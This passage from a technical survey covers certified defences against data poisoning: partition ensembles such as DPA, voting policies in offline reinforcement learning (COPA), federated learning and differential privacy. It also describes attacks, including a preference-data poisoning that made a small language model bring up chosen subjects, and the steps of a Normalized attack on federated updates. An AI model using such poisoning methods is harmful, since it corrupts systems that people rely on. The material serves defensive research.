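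The table shows how many of 10,000 predictions the certificates guarantee on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, with 50 classifiers. The poison budget is a percentage of the number of classifiers, so 10% means five changes. Adding or deleting a record counts as one change, and altering a record counts as two.

| Bagging method | Certificate | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
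| Ordinary | Separate | 7,432 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Collective | 7,727 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Jia and colleagues | 6,897 | 6,633 | 5,214 |
| Hash | Separate | 9,576 | 9,307 | 8,671 |
| Hash | Collective, in groups | 9,666 | 9,472 | 8,887 |

Most of the improvement comes from hash bagging. Collective certification adds a little more, but it has a greater effect on the number of predictions left at risk. On a bank customer dataset, with 20 classifiers and hash bagging, it reduced the number of predictions that one change might affect from 401 to 282.

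Chen and colleagues state that their collective certificate is stronger than Jia and colleagues' certificate for ordinary bagging, but the table supports this only for the smallest budget. At 10%, the collective certificate guarantees nothing, while Jia and colleagues' certificate still covers 6,633 predictions. The two make different assumptions about the attacker. The collective certificate applies to one fixed set of training samples, which it assumes the attacker knows. Jia and colleagues' certificate applies to the vote over all possible resamples, so the attacker can't exploit a few records that the defender happened to draw often. This suggests that anyone using ordinary bagging should draw the resamples after the dataset is final and keep them secret.

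### Bootstrapped Q-functions

Osband and colleagues applied resampling to Q-functions to improve exploration, not to resist poisoning. Their method builds on DQN (deep Q-network), which learns Q-values by trial and error, but trains ten Q-functions as separate outputs, or *heads*, of one network. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, so it explores with a consistent plan instead of taking occasional random actions.

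To imitate resampling, the method gives each head access to each episode of data with probability p. If r episodes are poisoned, a head sees none of them with probability

(1 − p)^r

With p = 0.5 and five poisoned episodes, only 3% of heads would have clean data. In their tests on Atari games, however, Osband and colleagues found similar performance whatever the value of p. They chose p = 1 to save computing time, which they describe as an "ensemble with no bootstrapping at all". The heads still differed because they started with different random weights and learned from their own value estimates. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) also gives every head all the data to save computing time. An ensemble called "bootstrapped" may therefore lack the protection that resampling can provide.

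*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to recorded data. Its method, PBRL, lowers an action's estimated value according to how much its Q-functions disagree about it. During training, it does the same for sampled actions that the dataset may not contain. PBRL averaged a normalised score of 74.4 on 15 standard locomotion datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL. The paper's training loss uses the same dataset for every Q-function, so the ensemble resembles EDAC and MSG more than true bagging.

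Neither Osband and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested their methods on poisoned data, and direct tests of bagged policies under poisoning are hard to find. The poor results of EDAC and MSG on corrupted data don't establish whether bagging would help, because each method trained all its Q-functions on the same records.

Resampling alone wouldn't make the clean-resample argument apply to these methods. The heads in bootstrapped DQN share most of their network, which learns from all the data, so poison can affect a head that never trains on it directly. In PBRL, the training target for each Q-function includes a penalty based on the disagreement among all of them, so one Q-function trained on poisoned data can change the targets of the others. Each member would also need its own network and targets that don't depend on the other members.

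How the members are combined also matters. PBRL trains its policy to choose actions for which the lowest of the Q-functions' estimates is high, so a single Q-function trained on poisoned data can make a good action look bad. If ten Q-functions each made ten draws from the hall records, at least one would almost certainly value going forward from the lobby at less than the locker's 4. A policy that used the lowest estimate would then leave every parcel in the locker. If the Q-functions voted on the action instead, the attacker would have to affect about half of them.

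Resampling could still help a defender find suspicious records. Ten Q-functions trained on the same hall records all give a value of 5, but with resampling their estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.5. This spread shows that the records conflict, but the defender can't tell from it whether someone altered them or the hall really does lead to the stairwell one time in five. The spread also shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 hall records, 200 of them false, and full-size resamples, the standard deviation would be only 0.25, while the average value would still be 5.

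## Ensembles trained on separate parts of the data

A *partition ensemble*, such as hash bagging in its simplest form, trains each model on a separate part of the data, so one false record can change at most one model's vote. A defender can then calculate how many false records the data can contain without changing the ensemble's decision, and does not need to allow for an unlucky random sample. Nearly all the proofs and experiments concern classifiers, although one test used language models.

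### How the vote works

Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed the standard method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It assigns each record to one of k parts using a *hash function*, the kind of fixed calculation behind hash bagging. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 100,007 goes to part 7. A separate model then trains on each part. The models vote on the label of a new image, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes earlier in a fixed list.

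Suppose an attacker adds or removes one record. Every other record stays in the same part, so only one part changes. The models for the other parts train on the same data as before and cast the same votes. At worst, the affected model switches from the winning label to a rival, which costs the winner one vote and gives the rival one. After r additions or removals, at most r models have changed, and the winner's lead has fallen by at most 2r. If the winner had n₁ votes and the rival n₂, the winner is safe as long as

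n₁ − r > n₂ + r

or n₁ − r ≥ n₂ + r if a tie goes to the winner. The certificate is the largest r that satisfies this for every rival.

For example, suppose 50 models classify a photograph. Cat gets 38 votes, dog gets 8, and the other 4 go to other labels. After 14 changes to the training data, cat still leads dog by at least 24 to 22. After 15, the vote could be 23 to 23, so cat is certain to win only if ties go to cat. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered record may belong to a different part. A certificate for 15 changes therefore covers seven alterations.

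The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses false records that land in 15 different parts. But even a unanimous vote of k models can withstand at most k/2 changes, which is 25 for 50 models.

### What the proof requires

The part to which a record is assigned must depend only on the record itself. If the defender instead assigned records to the parts in rotation, removing the first record would move every later record to a different part and could change all 50 models.

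Information can also leak between parts through preprocessing. Levine and Feizi built on existing code that rescaled images using constants calculated from the whole training set, even when a model trained on only a small subset. An extreme image could have affected every model through those constants, so Levine and Feizi calculated separate constants for each part.

Training must be deterministic, meaning that the same part always produces the same model. Neural networks are usually trained from random starting weights, on data in random order, so two training runs on the same part can produce different votes. Chen and colleagues point out that a prediction could then change even without an attack. Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. They use a different seed for each part so that the models' errors are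 less alike.

### Stable but possibly wrong

A certified label can be wrong, just as a certified action can. Suppose the photograph does show a cat, but an attacker had added one false record to each of 25 parts whose models would have voted for cat. If those models now vote for dog, dog wins by 33 to 13. The certificate for this wrong label covers at least nine changes, so the ensemble would still output dog even if the defender found and removed nine of the false records.

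A certificate covers the clean dataset only if that dataset is within the certified distance, and here it is 25 removals away. The defender can't tell from the votes how many records are false, so they need some other reason to believe the clean data are close enough, such as knowing how many records came from untrusted sources.

### More parts, weaker models

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table gives the accuracy without an attack for the individual models and the ensemble. The median certificate is the number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy is 50%.

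| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of ensemble | Median certificate | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | None |
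| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the ensemble is still right 93% of the time, probably because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. Learning to classify photographs from so few examples is harder. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 ensemble is wrong on more than half of the test images, so it has no median certificate.

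The best number of parts also depends on the size of the attack. With 50 parts, DPA's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 46% for 10 changes and 19% for 20. With 250 parts, it is 44% for 10 changes and 34% for 20. More parts raise the limit of k/2, but they also make each model weaker, which lowers the ensemble's accuracy even without an attack.

### Using each record more than once

The proof for DPA assumes that every affected model had voted for the winner. Some may already have voted for the rival, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) exploits this by giving each record to several models.

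*Finite Aggregation* splits the data into kd small parts and sends each part to d models. The defender trains kd models, each on d parts. With k = 50 and d = 4, there are 200 parts and 200 models, and each model still sees a fiftieth of the data. One false record reaches four of the 200 models, or one in 50.

However, the defender can now check how those four models vote. If three of them vote for cat and one for dog, turning all four to dog reduces cat's lead by six votes, whereas the DPA proof would assume eight. In general, a change in one small part reduces the lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

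(1/k)(1 + p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the affected models that vote for the winner and for the rival. DPA always assumes the maximum, 2/k. To certify r changes, the defender adds up the r largest reductions, since an attacker would choose the most damaging parts.

The gain is modest for the computing it takes. With k = 50 and d = 32, the defender has to train 1,600 models instead of 50. On CIFAR-10 in this setting, the new calculation gave 38% of test images a larger certificate than the DPA calculation would have given with the same models. The average increase for those images was 1.2 records.

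### Run-off voting

Plain voting wastes the votes of models that choose neither of the top two labels. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round. The first round finds the two most popular labels, and in the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose cat gets 20 votes, dog gets 14, and eight other labels get two each. Cat leads by six, so it can withstand only three changed votes under plain voting, even if ties go to cat. If 12 of the remaining 16 models prefer cat to dog, cat wins the run-off by 32 to 18 and can withstand seven changed votes in that round.

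The attacker has other ways to win, so the certificate has to cover both rounds. One is to knock cat out in the first round by getting two labels ahead of it, which would take more than seven changes here. Another is to help a third label overtake dog and then beat cat in the run-off, which would take at least as many changes as the harder of those two tasks. The route that needs the fewest changes determines the certificate for the whole election.

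The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. "Repeated DPA" trains 32 models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores, so each part still has one vote.

| Method | Models | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
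| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Repeated DPA | 1,600 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Repeated DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

A run-off adds two or three percentage points to DPA without any extra training. With 15 or more changes, DPA with a run-off does at least as well as Finite Aggregation, which uses 32 times as many models.

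Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but almost all of it comes from repeated training; for 20 changes, the run-off accounts for less than one point. The size of the jump is puzzling, because going from 16 to 32 models per part raised the certified accuracy of repeated DPA from 26% to 47% on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on the traffic signs. Something other than the number of models may have differed between the two CIFAR-10 runs.

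### How much poison any defence could tolerate

The certificates remain small even with these refinements. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that whether a completely different defence could do much better depends on how much clean data the task requires. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean records to make an accurate prediction, no defence trained on N records can tolerate more than an unknown constant times N/n false ones.

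Suppose the correct label for an image differs between two possible worlds, and a share δ of the records would have to change to make data from one world look like data from the other. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ records to tell the worlds apart, because a smaller sample would probably contain none of the records that differ. With N records, an attacker can hide the difference by changing about δN of them. If δ is 1%, the learner needs roughly 100 clean records, and in a dataset of 10,000 the attacker needs to change about 100. The same reasoning applies to the earlier choice between actions A and B, where an attacker could have falsified all 100 of A's rewards.

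Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the first, the learner has to memorise labels for m unrelated inputs, which takes on the order of m records, and an attacker can spoil a prediction by poisoning about 1/m of the data. In the second, the inputs already fall into separate groups and the learner only has to match each group to its label. In the third, the data in each class follow a bell curve, and the curves have equal width. The conjecture remains unproved for realistic tasks such as classifying photographs.

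If it is true, DPA is already close to the best possible defence, apart from a constant factor. A defender can divide N records into N/n parts of n records each. If the correct label leads its nearest rival by a share τ of the votes, the ensemble tolerates about

τN/(2n)

changes. With 50,000 records, 1,000 per part and a lead of 40%, that is 10 changes. The formula grows with N/n, as the conjectured limit does, so a large improvement would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

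To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the models on a wider variety of altered images, such as rotated or recoloured copies. The new models matched the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. Defenders could therefore split the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the number of changes they could certify at a similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs. Wang and colleagues credit the altered images, but they also used smaller batches and made at least three times as many passes through the data, so the altered images may not explain the whole gain.

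The conjecture applies to attacks on one chosen prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of attacks on overall accuracy, which have to make many predictions wrong with the same poisoned dataset.

### Shared features and larger models

A model can learn from fewer labels if it first learns general features of the images. Levine and Feizi used this to defend against attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each model trains on the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this raised the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 model from 23% to 76%, and that of the ensemble from 45% to 89%. The median certificate was 392 changed labels, or 0.8% of the dataset.

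In an extreme case, they sorted images of 1s and 7s into two clusters without using any labels, so labels were needed only to identify which cluster was which. They gave each of the 13,007 models a single label, and the ensemble kept its accuracy of 95.5% with up to 5,952 false labels, almost 46% of the data. This fits the conjecture, because a learner that already has the clusters needs very few labels.

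As with pretraining for bagging, these certificates fail if an attacker can poison the shared features, in this case by altering images. Features learned from a separate, trusted dataset would avoid this problem.

Another way to certify robustness to more false labels is to examine the models. DPA's proof assumes that one false label gives the attacker full control of a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates the ensemble's worst-case robustness from how the individual networks work. If changing any model's vote took at least three false labels, for example, a lead that covers 15 false labels under DPA would cover at least 45. Fewer and larger parts might then be better.

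Some datasets have too few labels to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. On the smaller datasets, labels and links were so scarce that an ensemble defending against changes to both could have only around 10 parts. Even with methods that made the individual models more accurate, the ensemble had hardly any usable certified accuracy against a single false label or link.

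*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small language model. Each copy was trained on a separate part of a preference dataset, which records which of two answers people preferred, and the copies voted on each token (a word or piece of a word). An attacker manipulated 10% of the dataset to make the model bring up a chosen subject. With one model trained on all the data, the attack succeeded 36% of the time when the subject was Trump and 24% when it was Starbucks. The ensemble reduced both rates to less than 2%.

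No certificate could have covered this attack, because a vote of 20 models can withstand at most 10 changes. The false records were probably spread over all 20 parts, in which case each model trained on about 10% poison, the same share as the single model. The ensemble may have done better because each model saw a smaller number of false examples and learned the planted behaviour less reliably, so that behaviour rarely won a majority. Poison designed for the ensemble might be more effective.

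## Policies that vote, and what can be certified about them

A partition ensemble can choose actions as well as labels. In COPA, Wu and colleagues' framework for offline reinforcement learning, policies trained on separate parts of a dataset vote at every step. The hash-and-vote proof for classifiers then applies to each decision. Certifying the return is harder, because one changed action can lead to states the policy would not otherwise have reached.

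### Voting on a single action

COPA uses a hash to assign each whole trajectory to one part of the training data, much as Levine and Feizi did with images, and trains a *subpolicy* on each part with an offline learning algorithm. In each new state, every subpolicy votes for an action and the ensemble takes the most popular one.

Each added or removed trajectory moves at most one vote from the winner to a rival. Suppose 50 subpolicies cast 30 votes for action a, 15 for b and 5 for c. After 7 changes, a still leads b by at least 23 to 22, but after 8, b could win by 23 to 22. The choice of a is therefore safe up to a poisoning size of 7, or three replaced trajectories, since each replacement counts as one removal and one addition.

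An attacker who wants c needs more changes. After 12 changes, c has at most 17 votes and a has at least 18. After 13, c could beat a by 18 to 17, with b still on 15. The possible actions are therefore only a for up to 7 changes, a or b for 8 to 12, and any of the three for 13 or more.

In this example b was too far behind to get in c's way. With votes of 10, 9 and 1, c has two strong rivals. Five changes would be enough for c to overtake a, but b would still have 9 votes. COPA's calculation takes this into account. Action x is possible at poisoning size K if

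Σ max(n_y − n_x − K + t_y, 0) ≤ K

where the sum is over all actions y, n is the number of votes for an action, and t_y is 1 if y beats x in a tie and 0 otherwise. The attacker can give x at most K extra votes, and each term counts the votes that must come from one rival. In the second example, c first becomes possible at size 7.

Wu and colleagues prove that nobody can improve these results without assumptions about how the subpolicies learn. Their proof uses a learner that finds the most similar recorded state and copies the action with the highest reward there. One false trajectory with an enormous reward then controls a subpolicy. A learner that limits the influence of extreme records, as Robust IQL does, might be harder to control, so an ensemble of such learners may withstand more poison than its certificate guarantees.

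### Safe actions and safe returns

Certifying each action doesn't give a lower bound on the return, as the parcel robot shows. Suppose 50 subpolicies control the robot, and ties go to the action that leads to a delivery at the office.

| Place | Votes for the delivery route | Votes for the alternative | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 40 | 10 (locker) | 15 |
| Corridor | 45 | 5 (turn back) | 20 |
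| Hall | 32 | 18 (stairwell) | 7 |
| Office | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The four actions tolerate almost 17 changes on average, but the return is safe only up to 7 changes. With 8, the robot might enter the stairwell, where the run would end with a reward of −10 and the return would fall from 7 to −13. The certificate for handing over the parcel would be useless, because the robot would never reach the office. Checking the actions on the normal route also doesn't show what the robot would do elsewhere.

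Wu and colleagues call states with close votes *bottleneck states*. An attacker can target only these. In Breakout, a video game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, one example is the moment just before the ball reaches the paddle. Moving the wrong way then loses the ball, whereas doing so a second earlier might do no harm.

### Searching for the worst return

To find a lower bound on the return, COPA searches the trajectories that an attacker could cause. It first runs the ensemble without poison and records the return. For each state along the way, it calculates how much poison would make another action possible. It then raises the poisoning size to the smallest of these amounts and follows the trajectory that results from the new action. The trajectory branches wherever the vote could select more than one action, and the lowest return on any branch is the bound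 for that poisoning size. COPA then raises the size again and extends the tree.

For the parcel robot, the bound is 7 for sizes up to 7 and −13 for sizes of 8 or more. From size 16 the robot might also use the locker, but that earns 4, so the worst case stays at −13.

The bound can be too pessimistic because the search works out the possible actions separately in each state, as if the attacker could poison different subpolicies each time. A real attacker has to produce every wrong action with one poisoned dataset. Chen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem for classifiers by certifying many predictions together.

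The search tries every possible action, so it needs a finite list of them and couldn't handle a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. It also needs a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the corridor floor were sometimes slippery, going forward once wouldn't reveal everywhere the robot might end up. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating each action many times to find the likely results, which would give a bound that holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

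The number of routes can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If two actions are possible at every step, there are about a million routes after 20 steps and a trillion after 40. When rewards are never negative, COPA abandons any route whose total reward already equals or exceeds that of the worst complete route. Even so, Wu and colleagues limited their main tests of the bound to between 30 and 400 steps, while a full episode of an Atari game can last tens of thousands.

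A more basic obstacle for many offline problems is that the search has to try actions in a copy of the environment, usually a simulator. A hospital may have no simulator for its treatments, but it could still certify the action in a particular state, because that requires only the votes.

### Voting over several recent states

Counting votes from recent states as well as the current one can strengthen bottleneck states. With a fixed window of W states, the ensemble adds up the votes from the last W steps and takes the action with the highest total.

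Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six subpolicies and two actions. In the current state, the subpolicies split three to three and the first action wins the tie, so changing one subpolicy could reverse the decision. But over the last seven states, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. Changing a subpolicy that voted for the first action all seven times can reduce this lead of 30 by at most 14, so the decision withstands two such changes with a lead of at least 2. Changing a subpolicy that already favours the second action can do less damage, and COPA calculates the possible damage for each subpolicy separately.

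The window helps only when the correct action is the same in neighbouring states. Suppose all 50 of the parcel robot's subpolicies vote correctly in every state, and the ensemble uses a window of four. When the robot arrives at the office, it has 50 votes for handing over the parcel and 150 older votes for going forward. It would waste one or two steps trying to go forward before the votes for handing over the parcel outnumbered the rest. The certificate for the first mistake would cover 16 changes.

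An adaptive window is meant to avoid this problem. At each step, the ensemble considers every window up to a maximum length and picks the one with the largest average lead per state. But this lets the attacker influence which window is chosen. In the example with six subpolicies and a maximum window of eight, the adaptive rule withstands only one change. If two subpolicies switch to voting for the second action in every state, that action leads by 4 in the current state, while the first action leads by an average of only 0.5 over all eight states. The ensemble therefore uses only the current state and changes its decision.

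Windows also make the bound on return harder to calculate. For a fixed window, a computer can quickly find how many changes an action withstands, but finding exactly which other actions an attacker could force is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. To force an action, the attacker has to take enough votes from every rival action, and one subpolicy may have voted for different rivals in different states. Choosing the fewest subpolicies to corrupt so that every rival loses enough votes resembles *set cover*, a standard hard problem. COPA instead compares the action with each rival separately. This never misses an action the attacker could force, but it may include some that no attacker could, so the bound on return is valid but may be lower than necessary.

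Wu and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of robustness, because the best attack aimed at a chosen action is hard to compute. But the result is weak evidence of protection in practice. The hard cases in the proof have many actions and long windows, whereas Freeway, one of the games they tested, has three actions, and their windows covered at most five states. An attacker can also succeed without finding the best attack.

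### Tests on two games and a driving task

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on the games Breakout and Freeway (in which the player crosses a busy road) and on Highway, which simulates driving in traffic. They trained the subpolicies with DQN and two related algorithms, QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average.

The table gives the average number of changes an action withstood with 50 subpolicies. A unanimous vote in a single state would withstand 25.

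| Environment | Algorithm | Current state only | Last four states | Adaptive window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Freeway | QR-DQN | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Freeway | C51 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Breakout | DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Breakout | C51 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Highway | QR-DQN | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
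| Highway | C51 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The number of changes to the dataset that an action withstands depends far more on the environment than on the algorithm. In Freeway, going forward is the right choice at most steps, so the subpolicies usually agree. In Breakout, the paddle often has to change direction, and the average action withstands only about two changes, which is equivalent to replacing one trajectory in a dataset of 209,049. Even a unanimous vote withstands only 25 changes, about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories for Freeway, so it withstands at most 12 replacements.

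Wu and colleagues report that QR-DQN and C51 consistently do better than DQN, based on the share of states that withstand each amount of poison. The averages are less clear. On Highway, C51 does better than DQN but QR-DQN does worse, and on Freeway the three are almost equal when only the current state counts.

With DQN and votes from the current state only, going from 30 to 50 parts raised the average tolerance from 9.9 to 16.8 on Freeway, from 1.1 to 2.1 on Breakout and from 4.4 to 7.2 on Highway. These increases are at least roughly in proportion to the number of parts, so the subpolicies seem to have agreed about as often when each had less data. Performance on clean data didn't fall, whereas the image classifiers that Levine and Feizi tested became much less accurate as the parts got smaller. The game datasets are large, however, and each of 50 parts still holds more than 2,000 trajectories.

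The next table shows the average return after training on clean data with DQN, again with 50 subpolicies. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps for the games and 30 for Highway.

| Environment | One policy, all data | Vote in current state | Last four states | Adaptive window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

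Voting on the current state alone reduced the return only slightly on Freeway and Highway. Some of the apparently large drop on Breakout may be due to chance, because the single policy's return had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs.

Fixed windows seriously hurt performance on Breakout and Highway. On Highway, the ensemble changed its action at 56% of steps when it used only the current state, but at only 26% with a window of four, so it couldn't react quickly enough to other vehicles. A policy can also have a higher certificate and still perform worse. With C51 and 30 subpolicies on Breakout, the window raised the average tolerance from 1.1 to 1.4 changes, while the average return fell from 52 to 14.

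The bounds on return followed a similar pattern. Policies could withstand more poison on Freeway than in the other two environments, ensembles of 50 subpolicies did better than ensembles of 30, and windows improved the bounds only on Freeway. The adaptive window sometimes gave lower bounds than the fixed one, either because attackers can manipulate it or because its bound is less exact. The runs were so short that the bounds cover only a small part of each game. Without poison, an ensemble of 50 DQN subpolicies earned a return of 4 on Freeway and 2 on Breakout.

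COPA takes far more computation to train and run than a single policy. Each Atari subpolicy trained for as many steps as the single policy, so an ensemble of 50 took about 50 times as much training. With the adaptive window, an episode of up to 1,000 steps on Freeway took 79 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

These experiments measured COPA's guarantees, not its resistance to actual attacks. The guarantees assume that one false trajectory can take over a subpolicy, even if the other 2,000 or more in its part of the data are correct, so real attacks might need many more false trajectories. COPA is restricted to discrete actions, but Liu and colleagues also cover a task with continuous actions by using randomised training instead of votes.

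### Policies trained by separate groups of agents

Voting can also protect *federated reinforcement learning*, in which many agents train a shared policy without sharing their trajectories. A server sends the current policy to the agents. Each agent tries it in its own environment and sends back an *update*, a proposed change to the policy's weights. The server combines the updates and repeats. Although the agents learn by trial and error rather than offline, a malicious agent can still poison the shared policy by corrupting its own trajectories or sending a false update.

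Averaging the updates gives one malicious agent unlimited influence, so many servers use a more robust rule, such as the median or trimmed mean of the proposed changes to each weight. FedPG-BR, a rule designed for reinforcement learning, keeps only updates that are close to the median in both size and direction. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) shows that an attacker can defeat these rules too.

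Their *Normalized attack* is designed to turn the combined update in the wrong direction rather than make it as large as possible. The attacker takes the update the server would have produced without an attack, rescales it to length 1, and adds a vector that opposes the honest agents' average in every coordinate. The attacker adjusts the strength of this vector by trial and error until the combined update points as far as possible from its original direction, then runs a second search to choose the length of the false updates. The attacker repeats this in every round, so small errors can add up to a poor policy.

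As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the agents into separate groups by hashing their identity numbers. Each group trains its own policy with one of the existing rules for combining updates, and the policies then vote on actions. A malicious agent can affect only its own group's policy, so the certificate has the same form as COPA's. For example, an action that leads by four votes is safe against one malicious agent, and against two if it wins ties.

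This guarantee is stronger than it may appear because its unit of poisoning is a whole agent. In one of the tasks, each agent collects 5,000 trajectories during training. If an agent falsifies them all, that amounts to thousands of changes under COPA but only one malicious agent under the federated certificate. An offline dataset from several robots or hospitals could be divided by source in the same way, which would help if the attacker controlled only a few sources.

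The certificate also covers attacks through an agent's environment, because Fang and colleagues' proof assumes a malicious agent can change its group's policy in any way. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, show that such attacks can harm the shared policy. Fang and colleagues consider these attacks impractical and didn't test them.

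For continuous actions, the ensemble uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the actions that the groups' policies propose. If there are G groups and m malicious agents, with m less than G/2, an attack can move the chosen action by at most

2w(G − m)/(G − 2m)

where w is the greatest distance between any group's action and the ensemble's action before the attack. With five groups, the limit is 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two. The formula can be far too cautious. When the action is a single number, such as a force, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With two of five groups corrupted, it must lie between the lowest and highest actions of the three honest groups, so it can move by at most w. The guarantee also concerns each action separately, and gives no bound on the return.

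Fang and colleagues tested the defence on three simulated tasks with 30 agents, nine of them malicious, divided into five groups. On Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, FedPG-BR earned the maximum return of 500 without an attack. The Normalized attack lowered this to 101 when all the agents trained a single policy, but the ensemble still earned 500. On Inverted Pendulum, a similar task with continuous actions, a single policy trained with the trimmed mean earned 153 when the malicious agents acted at random, while the ensemble earned the maximum of 1,000. The ensemble also did well on Cart Pole when 40% of the agents were malicious.

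The certificate can't explain these results. Five groups can withstand at most two malicious agents, and the experiments had nine or more, enough to put at least one in every group. Much of the protection must have come from the robust rule inside each group, since the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups averaged their agents' updates instead.

It is less clear why dividing the agents helped so much, since the average share of malicious agents per group was still about 30%. One possible reason is that the malicious agents were spread unevenly. A group with only one or two of them could train a good policy, and three good policies out of five are enough to win a vote. An attacker who could choose the agents' identity numbers might arrange a division less favourable to the defence. All the attacks in these tests aimed to make the policy worse in general, so the results don't show whether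 the ensemble would resist an attempt to plant one particular behaviour.

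## Training with clipped and noisy gradients

In a partition ensemble, most of the models are not trained on a given false record. Another approach trains every model on the whole dataset but limits how much any one record can influence the result. At each training step, the learner shortens unusually long gradients and adds random noise. This can give training a property called *differential privacy*. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data appear in a dataset, but it also limits the effect of poisoning. Most of the early work concerns classifiers, but Liu and colleagues have used the method to certify policies.

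### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and publishes it. If training without one patient's record would have produced almost the same model, nobody can learn much about that patient from it. Differential privacy makes this idea exact for training that involves random choices. Training M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

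P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. A nonzero δ, which is normally tiny, allows for rare outcomes that break this limit.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the definition to an attacker who changes records to make a particular outcome more likely. The attacker may know the whole dataset, the training method and the distribution of the noise, but not the random values the learner draws. For example, suppose that 5% of training runs on clean data produce a parcel robot that uses the locker. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes one record can raise this share to at most 5.5%.

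### Clipping and noise

A record affects training through its gradient, which determines how far and in which direction the record pushes the weights. Liu and colleagues use a standard procedure to protect against changes to transitions. Each step draws a random batch that includes any given transition with probability q. The learner then *clips* the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a limit C:

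g → g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Finally, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate and updates the weights. The setting σ is the *noise level*.

Clipping can help where an L2 penalty failed. In the earlier example, where one extreme false record reversed a slope of 1, squared error with each record's gradient clipped to length 1 gives a slope of 0.95. At that slope, the false record's gradient has a length of 390, which clipping reduces to 1. The ten clean records each have a gradient of length 0.1 in the opposite direction, so together they cancel it. The Huber loss protects Robust IQL in much the same way.

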